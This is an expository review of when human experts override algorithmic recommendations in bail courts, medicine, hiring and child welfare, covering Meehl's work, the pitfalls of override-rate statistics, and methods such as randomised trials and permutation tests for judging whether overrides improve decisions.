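# When experts override algorithmic recommendations: hiring, medicine, child welfare and the courts compared

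## What an override is and the four things it can mean

An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation of a statistical tool. Courts, hospitals, employers and child-welfare agencies use such tools to estimate who will miss a court date, die in intensive care, do well in a job or come to harm at home. In most of these places, a person makes the final decision. Researchers want to know whether that person's overrides are better or worse than the tool's recommendations. Psychologists were already debating a version of this question in the 1950s, when the tools were formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

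In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes these hearings in one large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest before the case ends. One report reproduced in the paper gave a defendant a 5 for missing court and a 4 for a new arrest, and recommended release on condition that the defendant check in with the pretrial services office in person. A judge who read this report and ordered detention would be overriding the tool.

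A *tool* here is any formula, score or model that produces a prediction or recommendation for a human who makes the decision. The bail city's tool is a points table. Age, earlier convictions, pending charges and similar facts each carry points, which add up to one total for missing court, from 0 to 73, and another for a new arrest, from 0 to 30. The designers grouped these totals into the six bands that the judge sees. The number the tool produces is the *score*, and ordering defendants by score gives a *ranking*. The designers also choose a *threshold*, the score at which the suggested action changes, and comparing a defendant's score with it gives the *recommendation*.

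Angelova and colleagues formalize this with two decision rules. X is the set of recorded facts that the tool uses, and a(X) is the score. The tool recommends release whenever a(X) ≤ s, where s is a threshold. The judge forms her own estimate of the risk, h, and releases whenever h ≤ τ, where τ is her personal threshold. Her estimate can draw on X, the score, the recommendation, and *private information*, V, meaning facts she can see but the tool does not use, whether or not they predict anything. An override is any case where the two rules give different answers. It is stricter if the judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, and more lenient if she releases someone it recommended detaining.

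Two judges can override a tool equally often for different reasons. Suppose the tool scores ten defendants for risk and recommends releasing the seven with the lowest scores. A judge who releases only the lowest five has overridden it twice. She accepts its predictions but detains people at a lower level of risk. A second judge also releases seven people, but she detains the defendant with the third-lowest score and releases the one with the ninth-lowest. She has also overridden the tool twice, but because she disagrees with its ranking.

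### Four explanations

The judge who detains may know something useful, as doctors often do. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, cite a study of critically ill patients in which a critical-care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a score that combines physiological measurements with chronic health problems. The doctor had examined the patients, taken their histories and looked at their laboratory results and X-rays, so he had a good deal of information that the score left out. A special case is the *corrective override*, in which the expert knows that the score or the data behind it are wrong, for example because the file lists a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. Overrides of this sort serve the purpose the agency bought the tool for.

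An override can also mean that the expert wants something different. Suppose a child-welfare tool recommends investigating only families above a certain risk score. A screener might also send investigators to families a little below it because she thinks missing a case of abuse is far worse than making an unnecessary visit, even though she may agree with every prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of the research on courts, that whether a 20 per cent or a 45 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk is a normative question. The same is true of a family's risk score. The expert and the tool can also have different goals, as when a hiring test predicts how long a recruit will stay but the manager cares more about how much the recruit will sell.

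How legitimate this is depends on what the expert's job allows. The law in the bail city lets judges consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, and it forbids them to detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. A bail judge who overrides the algorithm to punish someone is pursuing a different goal from the algorithm's, and one the law does not allow. The same motive could be proper at sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims.

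*Bias* is systematic misjudgement in one direction, such as giving a fact too much weight. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail judges whose decisions compared badly with the tool put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating factors noted in the report, which predict a lot. A judge who gives a defendant's probation status more weight than the tool does is not necessarily biased, because many pretrial tools are deliberately simple and the judge could be right. A *disparity* is a difference in decisions or errors between groups, such as Black and white defendants. It can result from bias or from an accurate reading of unequal circumstances.

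*Noise* is unsystematic variation in judgement, between people or between one occasion and the next. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of extracts from the book that started the modern dispute, describes three skilled readers of case files who tried to predict from a first interview which clients would make progress. Their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. Yet a crude index built from their ratings of particular features of the same interviews correlated 0.52 with later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The readers noticed the relevant features but could not combine them consistently. In court, noise can come from something unrelated to the case, such as whether the local football team won that week, which Angelova and colleagues give as an example of private information with no predictive value.

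Bias and noise can be hard to tell apart. Some bail judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The shift was always towards detention, which looks like bias, but the defendants affected depended on when cases were scheduled, which looks like noise. Either way, the judge made a mistake by her own standard, which the screener with the low threshold did not. The judge meant to detain the people most likely to offend or abscond, but she detained somebody else.

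The court record shows the same recommendation to release and the same order to detain in all four situations. Asking the judge for her reason helps only a little, because a judge who gives too much weight to an out-of-state address will sincerely say that she had relevant information.

### The formula and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl introduced the idea that people see things a formula misses, and that this is often less useful than it feels. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in his head, and in statistical prediction a formula weighs them. The terms refer to how the information is combined, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression as a number.

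Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the formula's predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. One study followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had both of those numbers, plus further tests, a personal record form and an interview, but their predictions were no better. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with one of three outcomes (success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis) and that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. He thought a sweeping generalisation premature.

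He also described when a sensible person should ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but when one occurs it determines the outcome. This is the best argument for letting experts override tools, and people have made it ever since about defendants, patients and job applicants.

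Its weakness is that real cases seldom contain anything as clear as a broken leg, which is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone from going to the cinema. A nervous manner in an interview has none of these properties. In a 1989 article in *Science*, "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment", Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so reverse more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

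The test is demanding. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An expert overrides it 15 times, correcting 5 of its 20 mistakes but turning 10 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent. To break even, half of her overrides must fall on the formula's mistakes, although mistakes make up only a fifth of the cases. The break-even point moves if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but she still has to find the formula's mistakes at a rate well above chance for overriding to improve accuracy.

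Intelligent people keep seeing broken legs that are not there partly because they look at one case at a time. Robyn Dawes saw this on the psychology admissions committee at the University of Oregon, which was about to start rejecting, unread, every applicant below a cut-off on grades and test scores. As a check, he secretly passed along to his colleagues any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. None of them was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a particular strength, there was another above it with a comparable one, so the strength stopped looking like a reason for an exception once the applicants were compared.

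Dawes and colleagues also doubt that many clinical psychologists get feedback by checking their prognoses against their clients' lives years later. They add that hindsight misleads, because once the outcome is known, it is easy to pick out the fact that "explains" it and forget all the people with the same fact in their files for whom things went differently.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, but Meehl wrote in the 1996 preface to his book that the clinician was more accurate in no more than 5 per cent. Since a formula also costs much less than an expert's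 time, matching the expert's accuracy is already a good result.

A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. In a Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe, parole interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail on parole within a year; the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula with three variables had a correlation of 0.22, which still leaves most of what happens to parolees unexplained. An expert who feels that the score misses something is right, but that doesn't mean she can supply what is missing.

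### When the expert has already seen the score

None of this quite answers the question about overrides, because most of those studies had the human and the formula predict separately and then compared the results, whereas a bail judge has the score in front of her when she decides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish whether a tool predicts better than judges from whether it improves their decisions, and warn that the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A tool can predict better than judges working alone and still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they disregard it. A judge who would do worse than the tool over a thousand cases might also be right in the thirty where she departs from it, and an average over all thousand cannot show this.

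Meehl's rule was that the clinician and the formula should work from exactly the same data. That is the fair way to compare two methods of combining information, but it removes the main reason for involving a human, who may know something the formula doesn't. In many studies the clinician had extra information and still predicted less accurately, which is strong evidence against the clinician. The few studies in which the human did better are harder to interpret, because the formula might have won with the same facts. That is roughly what happened in intensive care, where a later version of the score, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

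A few early studies did show people the formula's answer first. In a study by Melton, which Meehl reviewed, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When they knew the statistical prediction, their own predictions tended to be less accurate than it was, though this result was only borderline significant. But counsellors who predicted badly on their own did as well as the good ones when they could use the statistical table. Seeing the formula helped them, but their adjustments removed some of the benefit. In a later experiment, diagnosticians given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test made less valid judgements than the rule did. Another experiment gave people a rule that picked baseball's most valuable player correctly 70 per cent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because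 they used the rule less.

These results all agree, but Dawes and colleagues concede that "the number of contexts studied is small". The diagnosticians and the baseball fans also had little chance to discover facts that the rule had missed, whereas a doctor at the bedside has many. Real decisions also have a *missing-outcome problem* that a baseball quiz does not. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns what that person would have done if released.

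People using a tool can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* means accepting a tool's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. A doctor makes this mistake if she follows a dosing recommendation even though the chart in her hand lists the wrong body weight. This mistake involves no override, so a count of overrides will miss it.

*Algorithm aversion* means giving a tool's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. A hiring manager might stop trusting a test because one highly rated recruit quit within a month, while still trusting his own interviews after many similar failures. He will override the test often, and his record may look much like that of a manager who knows things the test can't measure.

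## Counting overrides

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which an official received a recommendation and could reject it. The statistic is popular because agencies can compute it from their own files before they know how cases turned out. It is also easy to misread, as the figures from the mid-Atlantic bail court show.

Angelova and colleagues have records of 37,855 hearings there between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention in 5,863 of them, and the defendant went free before trial in 3,142 of those (54 per cent). It recommended release in the other 31,992, and 3,784 of those defendants (12 per cent) stayed in jail. That makes 6,926 overrides, or 18 per cent of all hearings.

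Most overrides kept someone in jail, even though judges overrode 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and only 12 per cent of recommendations to release. Someone who saw only those percentages would probably think that judges were mostly more lenient than the tool. But out of every 1,000 hearings, the tool recommended detention in about 155 and release in about 845, so there were 83 lenient overrides and 100 stricter ones. (These figures are based on the paper's counts, which are more accurate than its rounded percentages. The percentages give 86 and 101.) Judges rarely rejected a recommendation to release, but they received more than five times as many of those as recommendations to detain.

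### Disagreement and influence

If judges override 18 per cent of recommendations, they agree with the other 82 per cent, but the tool may have changed few of those decisions. Most defendants pose little risk, and judges would release many of them without a report. To learn how much of the agreement comes from the tool, researchers have to observe how the same court decides without it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers did this. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing, or cash bail, where he must deposit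 money to get out. Court staff calculated the scores in every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the unseen recommendation in slightly over 30 per cent of cases. These were not overrides, because the judge had no recommendation to reject. With the printout, the judge went against the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases. Seeing the printout therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of just under 2 to 9.5 points after allowing for sampling error.

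The judge and the tool agreed in 716 of the 948 cases with a printout. They would have agreed in about 663 of these anyway, at the rate seen in the half without a printout, so the printout accounts for only about 53 agreements. This is a net figure, so if the printout also moved a few decisions away from the recommendation, it must have moved more than 53 towards it.

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, so even this effect would not have shown up in a count of bail decisions alone. But when the judge had the printout, the tool had recommended cash bail for slightly more of the people who got it.

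A tool can also have a good deal of influence in a court that often overrides it. The mid-Atlantic judges reject more than half of the recommendations to detain, but the release rate still falls by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk-scale threshold where the recommendation changes from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that threshold are nearly equally risky, so most of the drop must be a response to what the report displays.

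### Comparing one rate with another

The two courts can be compared by treating detention in the mid-Atlantic city and cash bail in Dane County as the harsher action.

| Court | Heavier action recommended | Decision was lighter | Lighter action recommended | Decision was heavier | Disagreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 5,863 | 3,142 (54%) | 31,992 | 3,784 (12%) | 18.3% |
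| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 344 | 195 (57%) | 599 | 89 (15%) | 30.1% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 335 | 162 (48%) | 613 | 70 (11%) | 24.5% |

By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the Dane County judge overrode a slightly smaller share of both strict and lenient recommendations than the mid-Atlantic judges did, but had a higher override rate overall. The Dane County tool recommended the stricter action in 35 per cent of cases, against 15 per cent in the mid-Atlantic city, and judges in both courts override strict recommendations far more often than lenient ones. An overall rate can therefore rise because an agency has lowered its threshold or because the police are arresting different people, even if judges treat each kind of recommendation as before. Anyone comparing rates should compute them separately for decisions stricter than the recommendation and decisions more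 lenient than it.

Even separate rates are not comparable if researchers disagree about what counts as following the tool. Money bail is hard to classify. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he pays and as detained if he does not, so the same order can be an override or not, depending on how much money the defendant has. In 82 per cent of the lenient overrides they counted, the judge had set money bail and the defendant was released, though some of those judges may have meant to keep him in jail.

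If we recount Angelova and colleagues' cases the Dane County way, treating any money bail as the heavier action, lenient overrides fall from 54 to about 9 per cent of detention recommendations. Stricter overrides rise from 12 to about 40 per cent of release recommendations, because the tool never recommends money bail and judges imposed it on roughly 9,000 defendants whose cases had counted as agreement. The overall override rate rises from 18 to about 35 per cent. Angelova and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that money bail seems not to change how people behave after release, and so mainly determines who stays in jail. Either rule is defensible, but override rates computed under different rules can't be compared.

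Who makes the override also matters. Before a mid-Atlantic judge sees the report, a pretrial services officer can recommend departing from the tool, with a supervisor's approval. Officers do so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. In 31 per cent of the judges' stricter overrides, an officer had already recommended departing from the tool. The judge in those cases accepted a colleague's recommendation over the tool's, so an agency that adds the officers' overrides to the judges' will count the same disagreement twice.

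Other overrides involve no judgement about the case. A child-welfare agency might require an investigation of every report about a newborn, whatever the tool recommends. A screener who follows that rule is not expressing doubt about the score, so the agency should count these cases separately. The count should exclude cases in which the official could not have followed the tool. Angelova and colleagues dropped 2,144 hearings because another authority had a hold on the defendant and the judge had no power to release him. If they had kept these hearings, any in which the tool recommended release would have looked like stricter overrides.

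Hospital software often alerts a doctor only when it detects a problem with an order, and she overrides it by dismissing the alert. Nobody logs the orders that trigger no alert, so an override rate for alerts is comparable to the bail court's 54 per cent, not its 18 per cent. One order can also trigger several alerts. If a doctor dismisses three and changes the dose because of a fourth, she has overridden 75 per cent of the alerts, even though she changed her only prescription in response to one.

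Some agencies show a score without a recommendation, so a researcher who wants an override rate has to choose the threshold, and the rate depends on her choice. Adding an explicit recommendation also changes what people do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can defend a release more easily if the tool advised it. The 14-point drop in the mid-Atlantic city combines the effects of the score and the recommendation, since the displayed score goes from 5 to 6 where the recommendation changes.

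In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show how an algorithm that deliberately withholds some recommendations can improve final decisions. An agency that adopted this idea would have to exclude cases without a recommendation when calculating its override rate. Otherwise, the rate would fall simply because those cases have no recommendation to override.

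### High rates, low rates and good decisions

A judge who ignores the tool's recommendations can have a lower override rate than one who considers them carefully. In the mid-Atlantic court, a judge who released every defendant without reading the report would override 15.5 per cent of recommendations, compared with the court's actual 18 per cent. A judge who released defendants at random, at the court's actual rate of 83 per cent, would override about 27 per cent, so the real judges did agree with the tool more often than chance would produce.

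A low override rate is good if the tool is accurate and staff have noticed, bad if they have stopped checking, and uninformative if the tool mostly recommends what they would have done anyway. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it can come from useful private information or from algorithm aversion. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often each of their 62 judges overrode the tool and how well the judge's decisions compared with the tool's, though with so few judges they could have missed a modest one. Still, a court that ranked its judges by override rate would be unlikely to identify its best ones.

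More agreement does not guarantee better results either. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final findings from Dane County. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Decisions had moved towards the recommendations, but 28 per cent of all defendants in the printout group and 27 per cent in the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference well within chance. Missed hearings and days in jail did not change significantly either. The researchers' best guess is that the tool did not sort defendants well by risk and that bail deterred few people.

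### What to record

An organisation that wants to know more than its override rate needs a record of every case, including those in which the official followed the tool. The record should include the score and recommendation as they appeared at the time, because developers revise these tools (the mid-Atlantic city has updated its own several times). An analyst who recalculates old scores with a new version will count some overrides that never happened and miss others that did.

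The most useful entry, and probably the one most often missing, is what the official intended to do before seeing the recommendation. If a judge intends to detain a defendant but releases him after reading a recommendation to release, the final order shows agreement, and only a record of her earlier view would show that the tool changed her mind. But recording a first view takes time and may make people reluctant to abandon it. The Dane County method avoids both problems by calculating every score and hiding a random half, but it measures only the tool's average influence and cannot identify the cases in which the tool changed the decision.

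The record of the final decision needs enough detail for someone else to recount the overrides under a different definition. For bail, it needs to include the amount, whether the defendant paid, and which official first departed from the tool's recommendation. Reasons are useful if people write them down before they know the outcome and cite a fact that an auditor can check, rather than "professional judgement".

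Finally, the organisation should follow up the outcome of every case in the same way and for the same length of time. Even a court that does this will have gaps because of the missing-outcome problem. In the mid-Atlantic data, the problem affects all 3,784 stricter overrides, more than half of the total.

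## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

Comparing outcomes after overrides with outcomes after officials follow the tool doesn't by itself show whether overrides improve decisions, because the two groups may differ in risk. In the mid-Atlantic court, Angelova and colleagues found that defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss a hearing or be arrested again than defendants whom judges released on the tool's recommendation. There would probably be a gap even if the judges' overrides were excellent, since the defendants released against the recommendation had high scores, and people with high scores miss hearings or are arrested again more often. A judge could release only the safest high scorers, and they could still be riskier on average than the low scorers.

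A fairer test would compare the people a judge released against the tool's recommendation with the people she detained against it, since she in effect released the first group in place of the second. If the people she detained would have behaved worse if released, her overrides did some good. But nobody knows how they would have behaved, because they were in jail.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge and a tool each release 825 of the same 1,000 defendants, but the two groups released differ slightly. The outcomes in this table are invented, and "failed" means that the person missed a hearing or was arrested again.

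| Group | Defendants | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both release | 735 | 110 |
| Only the judge releases | 90 | 22 |
| Only the tool would release | 90 | unknown |
| Judge and tool both detain | 85 | unknown |

The judge's failure rate is 132 out of 825, or 16 per cent. The tool's rate depends on the 90 people it would have released and she detained. If none of them would have failed, its rate is 110 out of 825, or 13.3 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 200 out of 825, or 24.2 per cent. So the tool's failure rate can move by about 11 points without any change in the court's records. The judge did better than the tool if more than 22 of the 90 would have failed, and worse if fewer would have. (The 85 people in the last row don't matter here, because neither the judge nor the tool releases them.)

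An analyst could estimate the missing outcomes from defendants who look similar, but this assumes that the judge chose the 90 without any insight into who was risky, which is what we are trying to find out. Of the 735 defendants whom both the judge and the tool would release, 15 per cent failed. If the same share of the missing 90 would have failed, the tool's rate is 15 per cent and the judge looks a point worse. But if she spotted signs of trouble that the tool missed, and 40 of the 90 would have failed, the tool's true rate is about 18 per cent and she is two points better.

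Angelova and colleagues show that this shortcut is valid only if judges' decisions about the people the tool would release are unrelated to how risky those people are. It is therefore most unfair to the judges with the best private information.

Employers have the same problem, because they never see rejected applicants at work. Hospitals are somewhat better off, since a patient whom a doctor wrongly sends home may come back.

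### Comparing at the same release rate

The judge and the tool in the example release equally many people for a reason. If she had released only 700, her failure rate might have been lower just because she took fewer chances. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a version of the tool that has her own release rate. They move the tool's threshold until it would release the same share of defendants as she does, and then calculate

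Δ = M(judge) − M(tool at the judge's release rate)

where M is the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who miss a hearing or are arrested again. If Δ is positive, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate, and if it is negative, they made them more accurate.

A judge who accepts the tool's ranking but detains more people than it recommends gets a Δ of zero, because the adjusted tool releases exactly the people she does. Δ can differ from zero only if she ranks people's risk differently from the tool. Δ therefore separates bad predictions from a different threshold, but it can't show whether she releases too many people or too few.

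Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had already studied bail judges in a related way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reach them at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Kleinberg and colleagues used these two facts to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues also rely on the near-random assignment of judges to defendants arrested at the same time and place, which arises because about 60 judges staff the mid-Atlantic court in rotating day and night shifts. If one judge released everyone the tool recommended releasing, her records would have no missing outcomes for that group. Because she received a fair sample of cases, the group's misconduct rate would also be the right estimate for the defendants her colleagues saw with the same recommendation. She need not be lenient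 in general, since she could follow every recommendation to release and still detain most people with higher scores.

When no judge releases everyone in the group, the researchers estimate the failure rate such a judge would have had. They plot a point for each of the 62 judges, with the share of the group the judge released on the horizontal axis and the share of those released who then failed on the vertical axis. They then fit a straight line through the points and read off its height at a release rate of 100 per cent. Suppose 12 per cent of those released fail when judges release 80 per cent of the group, and 13 per cent fail when judges release 90 per cent. The line then reaches 14 per cent for a judge who releases everyone. The actual estimate for defendants recommended for release was 13.8 per cent, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

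That gives the tool's misconduct rate at one threshold. The researchers repeat this at other thresholds, for release rates from just under 70 to 100 per cent, and join the results into a curve. Each judge's misconduct rate lies above or below the curve at her release rate, and Δ is the vertical distance between them.

Some judges handled only about a hundred cases, so luck can easily put a judge on the wrong side of the curve. The researchers therefore estimate the share of judges who truly lie above it, after allowing for sampling error, and warn that most individual estimates are too imprecise to grade a particular judge.

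#### What has to be true

The method works only if judges receive cases more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues tested this and found that judges on the same shifts received defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The adjustment for shifts also assumes that a judge who is lenient on one shift is lenient on the others.

The method works even if some judges predict better than others. Many studies that use differences in leniency assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. In this court, that would mean assuming the judges are equally skilled. The straight line avoids this assumption because a judge who releases everyone doesn't use her ranking of defendants, so its accuracy doesn't matter.

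The extrapolation is harder to trust, and I would not put much weight on the exact height of the line at 100 per cent. For the whole sample, the line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if the court released everybody. But the 83 per cent of defendants whom judges did release had a rate of 15.9 per cent. For both figures to be right, the people in jail would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent, which would make them safer than the people the judges released. This is a rough calculation, because only the 14.7 per cent figure adjusts for shifts. Its standard error of 1 point also becomes about 6 points on the 9 per cent, so the people in jail may well have been as risky as the others, or riskier.

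In a more cautious version of the analysis, at least 87 per cent of judges do worse than the tool, compared with 90 per cent in the main analysis. For this version, the researchers used the line only up to the release rate of the most lenient judge at each threshold, and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At low scores hardly any defendants remained, because usually at least one judge had released everyone.

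Without random assignment, the data are nearly useless for testing whether overrides improve decisions. The share of judges who do worse than the tool ranges from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether we assume that none or all of the detained defendants would have failed if released.

Even a well-estimated Δ is a total for all of a judge's overrides, so a judge with a Δ of zero might have made no overrides that changed the ranking, or fifty good ones and fifty bad ones. A negative Δ doesn't show that she has private information, because she may be weighing the recorded facts better than a simple points table does.

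### Hiding the recommendation at random

The fixed-rate comparison compares a judge who has the tool with the tool alone, so it can't show whether the judge would have decided worse without the tool. The Dane County trial can show this because the judge saw the tool's printout in only a random half of cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The court's records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of the missing-outcome problem.

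The trial can still measure how the printout changes the number of false positives. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 people in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. We don't know this figure, but randomisation makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance differences. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people without the printout and 580 with it, false positives fall from 140 to 120. This fall of 20 equals the rise in the number of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, which the court can count. The fall would be the same if the unknown figure were 650 or 800.

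So with enough cases, the trial's design alone would be sufficient to determine exactly how much the printout changes each kind of error, though not how many errors the judge makes in total. The estimate from 1,891 cases still has sampling error, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement.

The design requires that the printout affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, so she must not tell them what it recommends. It also requires that seeing the printout in one case not change how she decides the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge who reads hundreds of printouts might learn to judge cases the way the tool does, even when she has no printout. The trial would then understate the tool's influence, whether helpful or harmful.

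#### What the trial can only bound

To learn whether overriding the tool's recommendation helps, we need to compare the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, which it never did. Whether the printout helps is a separate question.

When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved, so we can tell whether the judge or the tool was right. When the judge and the tool agreed, they were either both right or both wrong. But in 70 of the 948 cases with a printout, the judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond, and we can't observe how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

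If none of those 70 people would have committed a crime, the judge made 70 mistakes that the tool would have avoided; if all of them would have, she avoided 70 that the tool would have made. The difference between their error rates can therefore vary by 140 cases in 948, or nearly 15 percentage points. Combining both halves of the trial can narrow this range, because the people in them are alike and outcomes missing from one half may be observed in the other. The range is also narrower when the judge and the tool agree more often.

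The researchers can apply the same bounds to any rule that produces a recommendation for every case, including one the court has never used. They tried this with Llama 3, an open large language model, by giving it the tool's inputs and asking for a decision.

#### How bad is each mistake?

An error rate treats unnecessary cash bail and a new crime as equally bad, and few people would. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the reader choose the exchange rate. They define the cost of a set of decisions as

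cost = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

with both errors measured as shares of all cases. If ℓ is 1, the cost is the ordinary error rate. If ℓ is 2, one unnecessary cash bail is as bad as two signature bonds that end in a new crime.

They then compared the judge with the tool at values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. For the sample as a whole, the judge working without the printout did better than the tool alone when ℓ was 1.78 or more. Below that the result was ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any value. The result therefore supports the judge only for people who think unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Anyone who thinks the crime is worse would set ℓ below 1, where neither was clearly better.

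The interim data cover only around 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present the results to illustrate the method. They also define a mistake only by what the person would do on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime on a signature bond, cash bail counts as the right decision even if he pays it and commits the same crime.

One comparison in the trial tests overrides directly. Among people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the researchers counted how many got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. These cases were successful overrides only when the judge had the printout, because without it she didn't know she was disagreeing with the tool. Subtracting the count without the printout from the count with it removes the disagreement that would have occurred anyway. The difference gave no clear sign that the judge had learned when to reject the recommendation.

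Few agencies have run a trial to test whether overrides improve decisions. Where there was no trial, some researchers have compared managers who often make exceptions to a job test with managers who seldom do. Others have studied what child-welfare screeners decided when a software fault showed them the wrong scores.

### Testing for expertise without a rival model

An expert may do better than a particular tool only because the tool is poor, and a better formula using the same facts might match her. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that avoids this problem by checking whether experts use relevant information that no formula could extract from the recorded facts.

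Two patients arrive at an emergency department with acute bleeding in the gut. They are identical on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Doctors use this score to judge how likely such a patient is to need urgent treatment. A doctor admits one patient and sends the other home. No formula based on those nine inputs can tell them apart. If the doctor can't either, she is as likely to have admitted the wrong one as the right one.

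The test repeats this comparison across many pairs:

1. Match patients into pairs that are as similar as possible on the tool's inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling, say, 1,000 times, and see how often it produces as few errors as the real decisions.

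If shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the real ones, the doctors must have been using something outside the inputs. This comparison is a permutation test of the hypothesis that the outcome Y is independent of the expert's decision Ŷ once we know the recorded facts X.

Alur and colleagues tested admission decisions for 3,617 patients seen at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 by swapping the decisions within matched pairs of patients. They treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after going home. One run used 1,000 perfectly matched pairs. In most pairs a swap changed nothing, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the 44 pairs where it mattered, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. Chance would produce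 about 22 of each, and the p-value was below 0.001.

This result doesn't depend on how bad we think each error is, because any swap that changes the number of errors either adds one wrongly discharged patient and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each.

#### Private information is not the same as accuracy

The doctors knew something that the score leaves out, possibly whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. But by the study's definition, their decisions were right only 55 per cent of the time, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 was right 79 per cent of the time.

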